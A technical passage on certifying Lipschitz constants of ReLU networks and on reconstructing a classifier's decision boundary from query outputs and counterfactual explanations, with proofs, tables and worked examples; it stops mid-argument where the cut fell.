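### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation replaces each ReLU with an inequality that holds whether or not the unit is active. If the input to a ReLU changes by s, its output changes by some p between 0 and s, so p(s − p) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest constant that follows from adding up such inequalities with suitable non-negative weights. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is simple enough to do by hand. Call the changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs p and q. Then

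s² − (p − q)² = 2p(s − p) + 2q(s − q) + (s − p − q)².

None of the terms on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |s| and the constant is at most 1. This bound is tighter than the norm product of 2 but above the true value of 0, because the inequalities allow one ReLU to be active while the other is inactive, although the two always switch together.

On real data, the bound from LipSDP can be very tight or rather loose. For a ReLU network that Splittgerber trained to predict the age of abalone, the bound was 11.22 and the exact constant was 11.21. For a network of the same shape with a different kind of unit, the bound was 8.83 and the exact constant was 4.49. Ebihara and colleagues offer a way to check the bound without computing the exact constant. They also solve a companion problem, the dual, and if its solution passes a certain test, the bound is exact. The solution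 then also identifies the input that changes the output most.

LipSDP's main drawback is that it becomes very slow for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, splits the problem into a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to depth. It also uses the fact that the inputs are limited to a ball around a chosen centre. At each layer, it bounds how far the number entering each unit can move from its value at the centre. If that number cannot change sign, the unit is either active throughout the ball, with slope 1, or inactive throughout it, with slope 0, and the method can use that exact slope.

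In the two-region example, the number entering the first unit is −0.2 at (0.3, 0.7) and stays between −0.3 and −0.1 within the ball of radius 0.1 around that point. The unit is therefore inactive throughout the ball, and the bound on the logit's Lipschitz constant falls from 5.66 to 4.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that their results are upper bounds for the entire ball. For a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they used the bounds to calculate a distance within which an image's classification is guaranteed not to change. This distance was on average 6.14 times the one from the norm product. Avant and Morgansen also identify units that cannot become active near the nominal input, and their method handles image classifiers as large as AlexNet and VGG-16. However, their constants bound how much the output can differ from its value at the nominal input, so they aren't guaranteed to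 hold between two arbitrary inputs near it.

### Exact computation by branch and bound

ExLipBaB computes the exact constant for Euclidean and other distances by repeatedly dividing the set of inputs into smaller pieces. It generalises LipBaB, an earlier algorithm for ReLU networks, to other piecewise-linear units. For a ReLU network, it works as follows.

1. Determine which units might switch somewhere in the set. The others have a fixed slope of 0 or 1.
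2. Compute an upper bound by letting the slope of each undecided unit be anything from 0 to 1. Multiplying the layers together then gives a range for each coefficient of the network's slope, and the bound comes from the largest absolute values in these ranges.
3. Take the piece with the highest upper bound and split it at the border of an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one. Check whether the split also settles any other units, and compute new upper bounds.
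4. When a piece has no undecided units left, the network is affine on it. The length of its slope is exact for that piece and is a lower bound for the whole set.
5. Discard every piece whose upper bound is no higher than the best lower bound so far, and continue until the highest remaining upper bound equals the best lower bound.

On the unit square of the two-region example, only the first unit is undecided. The income coefficient is between 0 and 4 and the other is 4, so the upper bound is the length of (4, 4), or 5.66. Splitting at x₁ = 0.5 gives exact values of 4 on the left and 5.66 on the right, and the algorithm stops. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the initial upper bound is 1. Splitting at x = 0 makes both units inactive on one side and active on the other, so the slope is 0 on both sides and the algorithm finds the true constant.

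In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, but a run that stops early still gives an upper and a lower bound. Restricting the inputs can greatly shorten the run. Splittgerber showed this on the wine-quality network mentioned above, which has two hidden layers of 24 GroupSort units. These units sort small groups of numbers instead of setting negative numbers to zero.

| Range of each feature | Exact constant | Time |
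|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

Going from the smallest box to all inputs increased the constant by only 27%, but the computation took 74 times as long. For this network, the main benefit of a small set was faster exact computation. Using a small set might reduce the constant more in a network with much gentler slopes in some places than in others.

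The algorithm's running time depends on more than the network's size. On a ReLU network of the same shape, trained on the same data, it had not finished after 12 hours. For a ReLU network with 44 hidden units that predicts bicycle rentals, the algorithm took almost 11 hours to find a constant of 10,802, which is so large partly because the outputs are not probabilities. The norm product was 30,848. LipSDP's most accurate variant returned 5,895, which is below the true constant and therefore not an upper bound. A supposedly certified bound is worth checking against at least a few sampled gradients, since a single longer gradient at an input inside a region would prove it wrong.

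### Targets that can only be queried

The upper bounds above all require the network's weights, which are often unavailable for the target. Queries alone can provide lower bounds. If two inputs a distance r apart have outputs that differ by u, the target's constant is at least u/r. In the two-region example, the inputs (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5) have probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.599, so the constant is at least 0.49. The inputs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.35) have the same two probabilities but are closer together, which raises the lower bound to 1.40. The true value is 1.41, but the query results can't show that the bound is this close.

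Without further information about the target, no finite number of queries can provide an upper bound. Suppose that a target with logit ℓ has answered any number of queries. Choose an input c that the target approves and that is not among the inputs whose outputs are known, and consider a second network with the logit

ℓ′(x) = ℓ(x) + ReLU(1 − k(|x₁ − c₁| + ··· + |x_d − c_d|)).

The added term is a spike of height 1 around c. It is a small ReLU network, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If k is large enough, the spike is narrow enough to contain only approved inputs and none whose outputs are already known. The two networks then have the same outputs on every query so far. But the sides of the spike have a gradient of norm k√d, so the second network's Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large, for both the logit and the probability.

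Counterfactuals don't solve this problem, because the spike only raises the logit of inputs that the target already approves. It changes no decisions, so every closest counterfactual stays the same. Both networks would give the same answers even if the target also returned its gradient at each queried input.

Queries alone therefore can't provide an upper bound on the target's constant. The owner could compute one with the methods above and publish only that number, which would reveal far less than the weights. An outsider could instead assume a limit on the target's size or weights, but any bound on the surrogate's error would then depend on that assumption.

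## The exact-recovery view: find the affine pieces themselves

When several queries land in the same linear region, they can reveal exactly what the target does there, though they can't rule out a steep slope elsewhere in the input space. Within the region, the logit is a·x + c, which has d + 1 unknowns for d features. The answers to a few well-placed queries determine all of them. A surrogate with the same values matches the target throughout the region, so its error there is zero and no Lipschitz bound is needed.

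### Recovering a region from its outputs

If the target returns probabilities, each answer gives a logit, ln(m(x)/(1 − m(x))), and therefore one linear equation in a and c. Inputs in the same region share these unknowns, so d + 1 such inputs are normally enough to solve for the slope a and the constant c. But an outsider can't see where the regions are, and d + 1 equations normally have a solution even if the inputs come from different regions.

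In the two-region example, the inputs (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have logits of −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The only affine function with these values is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8. Its slope, (2, 4), is wrong for both regions, because the second input is on the right of the border and the other two are on the left.

Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, detect such mistakes with one extra equation. Their method, OpenAPI, draws d + 1 random inputs from a cube around the input of interest. These inputs and the original give d + 2 equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the equations have no common solution, the method halves the cube's side length and draws again. In the example above, a fourth input at (0.3, 0.5) exposes the error because its logit is 0 but the formula gives −0.2.

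Cong and colleagues prove that a solution to all d + 2 equations is correct with probability 1. This guarantee depends on sampling the inputs at random. A fourth input at (0.6, 0.6) would have passed the check, because the wrong formula and the true logit both give 0.8 there. But the four inputs would then have been the corners of a square, which random sampling produces with probability 0. The method can fail if the input of interest lies exactly on a region border, since every cube around it then contains inputs from both sides.

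OpenAPI always needed fewer than 20 rounds in experiments on 784-pixel images. Each round uses 785 new inputs, so recovering one region took under 15,000 queries. OpenAPI also requires precise outputs. If the target rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, the equations will usually be inconsistent even within one region.

A passed check shows that the sampled inputs share an affine function, but not that this function holds everywhere between them. A narrow spike like the one in the previous section could still lie between the samples. The method recovers the piece's affine function exactly, but only partly determines the region where it applies.

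### Recovering a face from one counterfactual

Many lenders would give an applicant a decision and perhaps a counterfactual, but no probability. A closest counterfactual w to the applicant's input x still gives the boundary's orientation at w, because the line from x to w is perpendicular to the boundary there if the boundary is smooth at w. Dissanayake and Dutta prove this by showing that a ball around x touches the boundary at w, so the ball and the boundary share a tangent plane there.

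A short calculation gives the same result. Let v be any direction along the boundary at w. For a small number t, the boundary contains a point that differs from w + tv only by a term of order t². The squared distance from x to that point is

‖w − x‖² + 2t v·(w − x) + terms of order t².

If v·(w − x) were not zero, a small t of the right sign would make this less than ‖w − x‖². The boundary would then contain a point closer to x than w, which is impossible. So w − x is perpendicular to every direction along the boundary. (The argument assumes that w is not at the edge of the allowed inputs, where some of these steps would be unavailable.)

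In a ReLU network, the boundary inside a linear region is flat, so a point on a face and the direction perpendicular to it determine the whole face. In the two-region example, the refused applicant at (0.25, 0.3) receives the counterfactual (0.25, 0.5). The line between these points is vertical, so the face lies on the horizontal line x₂ = 0.5. A second applicant, at (0.6, 0.2), receives (0.7, 0.3), which places the other face on x₁ + x₂ = 1. Anyone who knows there are only two faces can recover the complete boundary by extending them until they meet at (0.5, 0.5).

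Counterfactuals show where the boundary is but not the scale of the outputs. For example, any logit s(x₂ − 0.5) with s > 0 fits the first answer.

If the target also returns the applicant's probability, we can calculate the missing number s, provided that the applicant and the counterfactual are in the same region. The applicant at (0.25, 0.3) has a probability of about 0.31 and so a logit of −0.8, which gives the correct value, s = 4. The calculation fails for the applicant at (0.49, 0.4), whose closest counterfactual is across the region border. This applicant's logit is −0.4 and the face is x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the calculation gives coefficients of about 3.64 instead of 4.

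### Why the choice of distance matters

A linear model's boundary is a single face, so one closest counterfactual w for an input x is enough to find it if the distance is smooth. Otto and colleagues get the face's direction from the gradient of the distance at w − x, which is a multiple of the model's slope. The model's decision at one point off the boundary then shows which side is favourable.

Their argument fails if the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features. The closest counterfactual then changes only the feature with the largest coefficient, so it gives little information about the other coefficients. For example, the boundaries x₂ = 0.5 and 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 0.625 both give (0.25, 0.5) as the counterfactual for (0.25, 0.3). Otto and colleagues therefore collect several independent points on the boundary and solve for the plane through them. This normally takes d + 1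 counterfactuals, but it can take 2d − 1 if the first few queries lie on the boundary.

A provider might instead return a point slightly beyond the boundary, so that the advice still holds after small changes. This margin offers little protection if outsiders know its size. With a smooth distance, one such counterfactual and one ordinary decision still determine a linear model's boundary, because the margin only shifts the plane by a known amount.

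Withholding counterfactuals from approved applicants makes a bigger difference. Dissanayake and Dutta show that n uniformly random queries then recover a linear model's boundary with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of the input space that the model refuses. If v is 0.1, a 90% chance of success takes 22 queries, whereas one query is enough with two-sided counterfactuals.

### From single faces to the whole boundary

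For a non-linear model, finitely many closest counterfactuals cannot determine the boundary without some assumption about its shape. Each counterfactual guarantees that the decision is constant in a ball around an applicant, but a ball touches a flat face at only one point. Between two such points, the balls always leave a gap next to the face, where the true boundary could have a small dent.

Dissanayake and Dutta first assume that the approved region is convex and its boundary smooth. The tangent plane at each counterfactual then has the whole approved region on one side. The surrogate approves every input that is on the correct side of all n planes, so it never refuses anyone whom the target approves, but it does approve some inputs just outside the true boundary. As n grows, the expected share of uniformly random inputs on which the two models disagree falls at least as fast as a constant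 times

n^(−2/(d−1)).

The exponent comes from the geometry of the boundary. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so n points on it are typically about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. The gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, so the exponent doubles to −2/(d−1).

Suppose the approved region is a disc of radius 0.4 in the unit square. Eight evenly spaced tangent lines form an octagon around it, and the excess area is about 2.8% of the square. With 16 lines it is about 0.7%, so doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to roughly a quarter. With more features, the error falls much more slowly. At this rate, halving it takes twice as many queries when d = 3 and 32 times as many when d = 11. The error fell faster than this in Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, so the rate may overstate the number of queries needed in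 practice.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose boundaries have flat faces and sharp bends. If the approved region of such a network is convex, one counterfactual on each face is enough to recover the boundary exactly. But for most networks there is no reason to expect a convex region.

### The chance of reaching every cell

For ReLU networks in general, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input cube into small cells of side ε and assume the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One closest counterfactual in such a cell then determines the boundary there. Recovery succeeds if every cell the boundary crosses contains at least one counterfactual.

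Let k be the number of boundary cells. For each of them, consider the set of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls in that cell, and let v* be the volume of the smallest of these sets. A uniformly random query fails to produce a counterfactual in a given cell with probability at most 1 − v*, so n independent queries all fail with probability at most (1 − v*)^n. Adding this up over the k cells gives

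P(recovery) ≥ 1 − k(1 − v*)^n.

The published proof treats the sum of the k failure probabilities as the exact probability that some cell has no counterfactual. The sum is only an upper bound, because several cells can be empty at once, but an upper bound is enough for the theorem.

With cells of side 0.2, the boundary in the two-region example passes through five cells. One of them contains the bend at (0.5, 0.5) and so violates the assumption. Of the other four, the cell in the lower right corner is the least likely to contain a counterfactual, with v* = 0.04 if only refused applicants receive counterfactuals. The probability that all four cells contain a counterfactual after n queries is therefore at least 1 − 4(0.96)^n. This bound is about 0.93 for 100 queries, but it is negative for 20 queries and so provides no guarantee.

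Twenty random queries would be enough for someone who knows there are only two faces. The refused applicants whose closest counterfactual is on the left face fill about 0.198 of the square, and those whose closest counterfactual is on the right face fill about 0.177, so twenty queries reach both faces with a probability of about 97%. The theorem requires many more because it treats each cell separately, even if several cells contain parts of the same face.

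The bound is also positive only if the number of queries, n, is greater than about k ln k, or 6,900 queries for 1,000 boundary cells. This is because the sets of inputs that lead to different cells don't overlap, so v* can be at most 1/k. Smaller cells make the flatness assumption more plausible, but they increase k, and for a given ε the number of cells can rise very steeply with the number of features.

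For a real target, the cells may have to be tiny, because region borders can be as close together as in Hanin and Rolnick's trained networks. Dissanayake and Dutta argue that cells with a bend become a negligible share of the boundary cells as ε shrinks. That is a reasonable argument for high fidelity but not for exact recovery, because a surrogate can still be wrong in those cells. An outsider also can't calculate k or v* without knowing the boundary.

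### Decision trees, which have no Lipschitz constant

Exact recovery is also possible for models whose outputs jump, such as decision trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and its output can jump when an input crosses that threshold. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump, so Lipschitz bounds are useless there. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) nevertheless recovers trees and tree ensembles with provably perfect fidelity.

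They start with a box that contains all inputs and query the closest counterfactual to its centre. Every feature that differs between the two points reveals a threshold, and they cut the box there. In one of their examples, the centre (0.5, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the first cut is at x₂ = 0.4. They then repeat this in each smaller box, considering only counterfactuals inside it. If there are none, the decision is the same throughout the box.

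This last kind of answer makes complete recovery possible because it rules out a hidden dent anywhere in the box. Ordinary counterfactual explanations don't provide it. The method needs a service that can search any chosen box and guarantee that it has missed nothing.

The worst-case number of queries depends on the product of the number of thresholds for each feature. With three thresholds on each of two features, there are up to 16 boxes and the method needs at most 31 queries. In experiments on single trees, Khouna and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method, which also required knowing which leaf each input reached. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the total number of nodes, probably because many splits were redundant.

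### How much depends on the closest counterfactual

A counterfactual that is nearly the closest can give a badly wrong face. Suppose the applicant at (0.25, 0.3) receives (0.30, 0.5) instead of (0.25, 0.5). This point is also on the boundary and only about 3% farther away, but the line to it is tilted by 14 degrees, so the recovered face is too. The recovered face runs from (0, 0.575) to (0.5, 0.45), while the true face is level at 0.5.

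A point on a flat face at an angle θ from the perpendicular is 1/cos θ times as far from the input as the closest point. For small angles this is about 1 + θ²/2, with θ in radians, so a small excess in distance allows a large error in direction. An excess of 1% allows a tilt of 8 degrees. An algorithm that finds counterfactuals of almost minimal length may therefore work very well for applicants but be unsuitable for exact recovery.

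Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in their survey, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterfactual within a given cost. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, even for networks with one hidden layer. Here n is the size of the network, p is any polynomial, and their measure of quality combines the cost of the change with a penalty for missing the requested output.

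The new theorem concerns worst-case complexity with binary features, such as whether an applicant owns a home. Artelt and colleagues describe the complexity for continuous features as largely unexplored, and results for binary features don't always carry over to continuous ones. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, their survey lists the problem as NP-complete with binary features but solvable in polynomial time with continuous features and Euclidean distance. So the theorem makes a fast general method for ReLU networks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out finding the closest counterfactual for a particular small network with continuous inputs.

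Experiments suggest that running time depends greatly on the task. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to list all the counterfactuals of tree ensembles that change the fewest features. This exceeded their 300-second limit in 428 of 3,755 cases, and one completed case had 17,697 such counterfactuals. For ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, they instead looked for a set of features that can change the decision and from which no feature can be dropped, which took 0.31 seconds on average. Exact recovery needs only a single counterfactual, but unlike in either of these tasks, it must be the closest in Euclidean distance.

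Villani, Albini and colleagues solve this exact problem for small networks in *PICE*. Their algorithm first finds all the network's linear regions by building up activation patterns one unit at a time. When a partial pattern turns out to be impossible, the algorithm discards every pattern that contains it. It then cuts each region along the decision boundary, keeps the parts with the desired decision, and finds the point in those parts nearest to the original input. They prove that this point is always the closest counterfactual.

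PICE was tested on networks with three layers of seven units and compared with faster methods, including Wachter and colleagues' gradient-based search.

| Method | Always the closest? | Average distance, census data | Time, census data | Average distance, loan data | Time, loan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | No | 0.687 | 0.28 s | 0.087 | 0.009 s |
| PICE, all regions | Yes | 0.064 | 64 s | 0.015 | 42 s |
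| PICE, only regions that contain data | No | 0.064 | 0.50 s | 0.015 | 0.48 s |
| PICE, regions sampled near the input | No | 0.507 | 0.71 s | 4.53 | 0.67 s |

Gradient-based search found counterfactuals that were on average about 11 times as far away as the closest ones on the census data and 6 times as far on the loan data. At such distances, the direction to the counterfactual is a very poor guide to the direction of the face. Searching only the regions that contain data gave the same average distances as the full search in about a hundredth of the time, but it is not guaranteed to do so for other networks.

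A network with 21 hidden units is tiny, and the full search must list every region. PICE also requires the weights, so only the target's owner could use it to answer queries. An outsider would have to trust that the answers are the closest counterfactuals, and an owner who wants to protect the model has good reason to return other points.

Counterfactuals that aren't the closest can still be useful. If they lie exactly on the boundary, any d of them in general position on the same face determine that face, and one more can be used to check the result, as in OpenAPI. They can also serve as ordinary training examples for a surrogate. Khouna and colleagues tested two methods that train surrogates this way and got higher fidelity with counterfactuals from a heuristic than with optimal ones, perhaps because the heuristic produced more varied points. But this training doesn't guarantee that the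 surrogate's affine pieces are the target's.

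## The covering view: matched outputs at nearby counterfactuals bound the deviation

A surrogate can have the wrong affine pieces and still give nearly the right outputs. If it agrees with the target at a counterfactual, the models' local Lipschitz constants limit how fast their outputs can diverge with distance from that point. So if the counterfactuals leave no large gaps along the decision boundary and neither model is very steep, their outputs must be close there.

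### The theorem and its corollary

Dissanayake and Dutta prove two results of this kind. Their theorem uses the same grid as their recovery result, with cells of side ε. Suppose that target and surrogate are both ReLU networks and that m̃(w) = m(w) at every counterfactual w. Then at any input x in a cell that the decision boundary crosses,

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ √d (γ_m + γ_m̃) ε

with probability at least 1 − k(1 − v*)^n. Here γ_m and γ_m̃ are the local Lipschitz constants of the two models' probabilities, and √d ε is the length of a cell's diagonal. The probability is the one from the recovery result, that n uniformly random queries put at least one closest counterfactual in each of the k boundary cells.

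The corollary needs neither the grid nor the random queries. If both models are locally Lipschitz, agree at every counterfactual, and the counterfactuals form a δ-cover of the target's boundary, then

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ (γ_m + γ_m̃) δ

at every point x of that boundary. Both results come from the 2024 paper. Dissanayake's list of publications also includes a 2026 journal article by the same two researchers, *Foundations of Efficient Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*.

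The theorem can require far more data than the corollary. In the two-region example, the target's constant is 1.41. If the surrogate has the same constant, the theorem's bound is exactly 4ε, so guaranteeing a deviation of at most 0.1 takes cells of side 0.025. The boundary crosses about 40 of them. If only refused applicants receive counterfactuals, v* is 0.000625, and the guaranteed probability reaches 90% only after about 9,600 random queries. The corollary gives the same limit on the boundary itself with 18 evenly spaced counterfactuals. The theorem needs more data partly because it also covers off-boundary inputs in the boundary cells, but mostly because random queries take a long time to reach every cell.

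### The proof

Take an input x and a counterfactual w at which the models agree. Since m(w) − m̃(w) is zero, adding it changes nothing:

|m̃(x) − m(x)| = |m̃(x) − m̃(w) + m(w) − m(x)|.

The right-hand side now contains the surrogate's change between w and x and the target's change between the same two points. By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ |m̃(x) − m̃(w)| + |m(w) − m(x)|.

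The Lipschitz inequality limits each term:

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ γ_m̃‖x − w‖ + γ_m‖x − w‖ = (γ_m + γ_m̃)‖x − w‖.

The last step is to bound the distance. Two points in the same cell are at most √d ε apart, which gives the theorem. In a δ-cover, each boundary point has a counterfactual within δ of it, which gives the corollary.

The triangle inequality allows for one model's output rising while the other's falls, as happens with the target m and the model 1 − m. The two are equal on the decision boundary, where both output 0.5. In the two-region example, the input (0.25, 0.6) is 0.1 from the counterfactual (0.25, 0.5). At that input, m outputs 0.599 and 1 − m outputs 0.401, so the deviation is 0.198. Both Lipschitz constants are 1 in this region, so the bound is 0.2. A bound that uses only the two constants and the distance therefore cannot be much tighter.

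### How little the corollary requires

The proof uses counterfactuals only as points where the models agree, so they don't have to be the closest ones. This is a major advantage over exact recovery, where giving the applicant at (0.25, 0.3) the counterfactual (0.30, 0.5) instead of (0.25, 0.5) caused a 14-degree error in the face. Here the same substitution moves a matched point by 0.05, so its distance to any other input changes by at most 0.05. The cover may improve if the less direct counterfactuals are more varied. Ordinary inputs would also work if the surrogate matched the target there and they were close enough to the boundary.

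The theorem needs closest counterfactuals only for its probability. If a provider returns other points, a random query may land in the set of inputs whose closest counterfactual lies in a certain cell, yet produce a counterfactual outside it. The error bound still holds in every cell that contains a counterfactual.

The proof also doesn't use linear regions, so the target could be a ReLU network and the surrogate a network with smooth units, or the reverse. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also uses only Lipschitz continuity to show what a counterfactual reveals about nearby inputs. If a model's score g has Lipschitz constant L, every input closer to a counterfactual w than |g(w)|/L receives the same decision as w. In the two-region example, the counterfactual (0.25, 0.6) has a logit of 0.4 and the constant around it is 4, so the decision cannot change within a distance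 of 0.1, which is exactly the point's distance from the boundary. For a counterfactual on the boundary, this radius is zero, but the covering bound still limits the outputs nearby.

Some continuity is essential, though, and Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that decision trees may lack it.

### What the theorem's probability covers

The theorem requires a counterfactual in every boundary cell, so its probability is more pessimistic than most users need. For one applicant, only the applicant's own cell matters. If a share v of the input space leads to counterfactuals in that cell, n random queries put at least one counterfactual there with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n. With cells of side 0.2, the lower right corner of the two-region example has v = 0.04, so 20 queries succeed with a probability of about 56%, whereas the guarantee for all cells together was uninformative at 20 queries.

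Unlike exact recovery, the error bound also holds in cells where the boundary bends, because the proof above doesn't use the boundary's shape. The bend at (0.5, 0.5) lies in one such cell, and the refused applicants whose closest counterfactual is in that cell occupy about 3.6% of the square. Including this cell makes k = 5 and v* = 0.036, and the probability that all five cells contain a counterfactual after 100 queries is at least 0.87.

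### Which Lipschitz constants to use

Dissanayake and Dutta justify the two constants by treating both models as affine within each boundary cell, but neither model generally is. The sigmoid makes the output nonlinear even where the logit is affine. The surrogate has its own region borders, which can run through any cell, and the target may also have several regions in a cell, even if its boundary is flat there.

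The theorem still holds when the outputs aren't affine, because a Lipschitz constant still exists. But the slope measured at one input may not apply throughout the cell. The paper's definition of local Lipschitz continuity doesn't ensure that it does, because the neighbourhood it guarantees around x may be too small to contain w.

Consider a surrogate for the two-region network with the logit

4x₂ − 2 + 100 ReLU(x₁ − 0.30) − 100 ReLU(x₁ − 0.34).

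The surrogate matches the target at the counterfactual (0.25, 0.5), where both logits are zero. Its logit rises by 4 between x₁ = 0.30 and x₁ = 0.34, then stays 4 above the target's until x₁ = 0.5. At (0.38, 0.5), the surrogate's output is about 0.982 and the target's is 0.5, a deviation of 0.482. Near both points, the surrogate's logit has slope (0, 4), so its probability changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The target's constant is also 1, and the points are 0.13 apart, so a bound computed from the local slopes would be 0.26. The true deviation is nearly twice that, although both points lie in the same cell of side 0.2.

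The remedy is to use constants that hold over a single convex set containing both x and w. For the theorem, this set can be the cell, and for the corollary, it can be the part of the input cube within δ of w, or the whole cube. For a ReLU network, a valid constant for the probability is a quarter of the largest norm of the logit's gradient in that set.

In the example, the steepest slope is (100, 4), which gives a constant of 25 for the surrogate. The bound becomes 3.4, which is correct but useless, since probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A gradient check at the matched points would have missed the problem, but methods that certify an upper bound over a set would have found it.

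### A surrogate with two matched counterfactuals

A simpler surrogate for the two-region network shows how loose the covering bound can be even without such a cliff. Suppose that the counterfactuals are (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), one on each face of the boundary. A linear surrogate with the logit

2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

is zero at both points and therefore matches the target there. Its slope, (2, 4), has length 4.47, so the constant for its probability is 1.12. Its boundary is a straight line through the two counterfactuals and misses the bend.

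At the bend, (0.5, 0.5), the surrogate's logit is 0.5 and its output is 0.622, so the true deviation is 0.122. The nearer counterfactual, (0.25, 0.5), is 0.25 away. The segment between the two points lies in the left-hand region, where the target's constant is 1, so the bound is (1 + 1.12) × 0.25, or about 0.53.

The corollary's uniform bound uses the largest gap in the cover, which is at the corner (1, 0), about 0.354 from (0.75, 0.25). The target's constant for the whole square is 1.41, so the bound is (1.41 + 1.12) × 0.354, or about 0.90.

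Neither number narrows the range of possible deviations. On the boundary, the target's output is 0.5 and the surrogate's is between 0 and 1, so the deviation is already at most 0.5. With these constants, the formula gives a bound below 0.5 only if δ is less than about 0.2.

### On the boundary, the target's constant drops out

A small change to the proof makes the bound much better. If the counterfactuals lie exactly on the decision boundary, then m(x) and m(w) are both 0.5 for every x on the boundary. The target doesn't change between the two points, so there is no reason to allow for a change. What remains is

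|m̃(x) − m(x)| = |m̃(x) − m̃(w)| ≤ γ_m̃ δ.

For the linear surrogate, this lowers the bound at the bend from 0.53 to 0.28 and the uniform bound from 0.90 to 0.40. It also removes the need for an upper bound on the target's constant, which queries alone can't provide. Whoever trains the surrogate has its weights and can often compute γ_m̃, or at least a certified upper bound on it. But the gap δ still depends on the target's boundary, so an outsider needs some other reason to believe that the counterfactuals cover that boundary.

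Applying the sigmoid last helps a little more. Let Γ be the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate's logit. The logit is zero at w and so lies between −Γδ and Γδ at x, which gives

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ σ(Γδ) − 0.5.

This is always below 0.5 because it accounts for the sigmoid flattening out. With Γ = 4.47 and δ = 0.354, it is about 0.33.

Most of the remaining excess comes from the direction of the surrogate's slope. The slope (2, 4) points mainly across the boundary, but only its component along a face affects the logit when moving from w to x on that face. The surrogate's logit changes by 2 per unit of distance on the left face, which is horizontal, and by about 1.41 on the right face. The longest distance to a counterfactual on the same face is 0.25 on the left and 0.354 on the right, so the logit changes by at most 0.5 on either face, which corresponds to a deviation of 0.122.

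| Calculation | Bound at the bend | Bound for the whole boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' constants | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Surrogate's constant only | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Surrogate's constant, sigmoid applied last | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Surrogate's slope along each face | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| True largest deviation | 0.122 | 0.122 |

The calculation along the faces is exact here because the surrogate is linear, but it requires the direction of each face. Only closest counterfactuals reveal that direction, though the corollary doesn't require them. If x and w are on the same face, a user who has closest counterfactuals can subtract the part of the surrogate's slope that points across the face and bound only what is left.

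### What a small bound rewards

Without information about direction, the bound γ_m̃ δ can't be improved. Consider the surrogate

m̃(x) = 0.5 + γ · (distance from x to the nearest counterfactual).

It equals 0.5 at every counterfactual, and its Lipschitz constant is γ, because the distance from x to the nearest counterfactual changes by at most the distance x moves. At the boundary point farthest from any counterfactual, its deviation is exactly γδ (if γδ is at most 0.5, so that the output is still a probability). This isn't a ReLU network, but the corollary doesn't require one. This case therefore can't be ruled out from γ_m̃ and δ alone.

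The bound can also be lower for a flat surrogate than for an accurate one. A surrogate that returns 0.5 for every input approves everybody, but it matches the target at every counterfactual on the boundary. Its constant is zero, so the bound is zero, which equals its actual deviation on the boundary. A surrogate whose logit is ten times the target's makes every decision correctly and also has zero deviation on the boundary, but its constant is 14.1, so with δ = 0.354 the bound is 5.0.

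Ordinary training examples prevent the surrogate from being completely flat. The applicant at (0.25, 0.3) has a probability of 0.31, and the nearest counterfactual is 0.2 away. A surrogate that matches both outputs must change by 0.19 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant γ_m̃ is at least 0.95. The data don't impose an upper limit on γ_m̃. Collecting more counterfactuals reduces δ, but a flexible surrogate might fit them with steep slopes in between, which increases γ_m̃. Halving δ therefore halves the bound only if the surrogate gets no steeper, and γ_m̃ must be recomputed after each round of training.

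### When the outputs don't quite match

Training rarely makes two outputs exactly equal. Let η be the size of the mismatch at a counterfactual, |m̃(w) − m(w)|. The difference between the models at x then has three parts:

m̃(x) − m(x) = [m̃(x) − m̃(w)] + [m̃(w) − m(w)] + [m(w) − m(x)].

The middle part has size η, and the Lipschitz inequality limits the other two as before, so

|m̃(x) − m(x)| ≤ (γ_m + γ_m̃)‖x − w‖ + η.

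The mismatch does not shrink as the cover becomes finer. If η is 0.05 at every counterfactual, even a perfect cover guarantees only that the deviation on the boundary is at most 0.05.

A mismatch can also arise when the counterfactual isn't on the boundary. In Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, the target's output at a counterfactual was often above 0.5. If a surrogate's builder sees only the favourable decision and assumes an output of 0.5, the surrogate will be wrong at w even if training works perfectly.

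For inputs on the boundary, this turns out to be less harmful than it looks. Since m(x) is 0.5 there whatever the target does at w, we can compare the surrogate with 0.5 directly:

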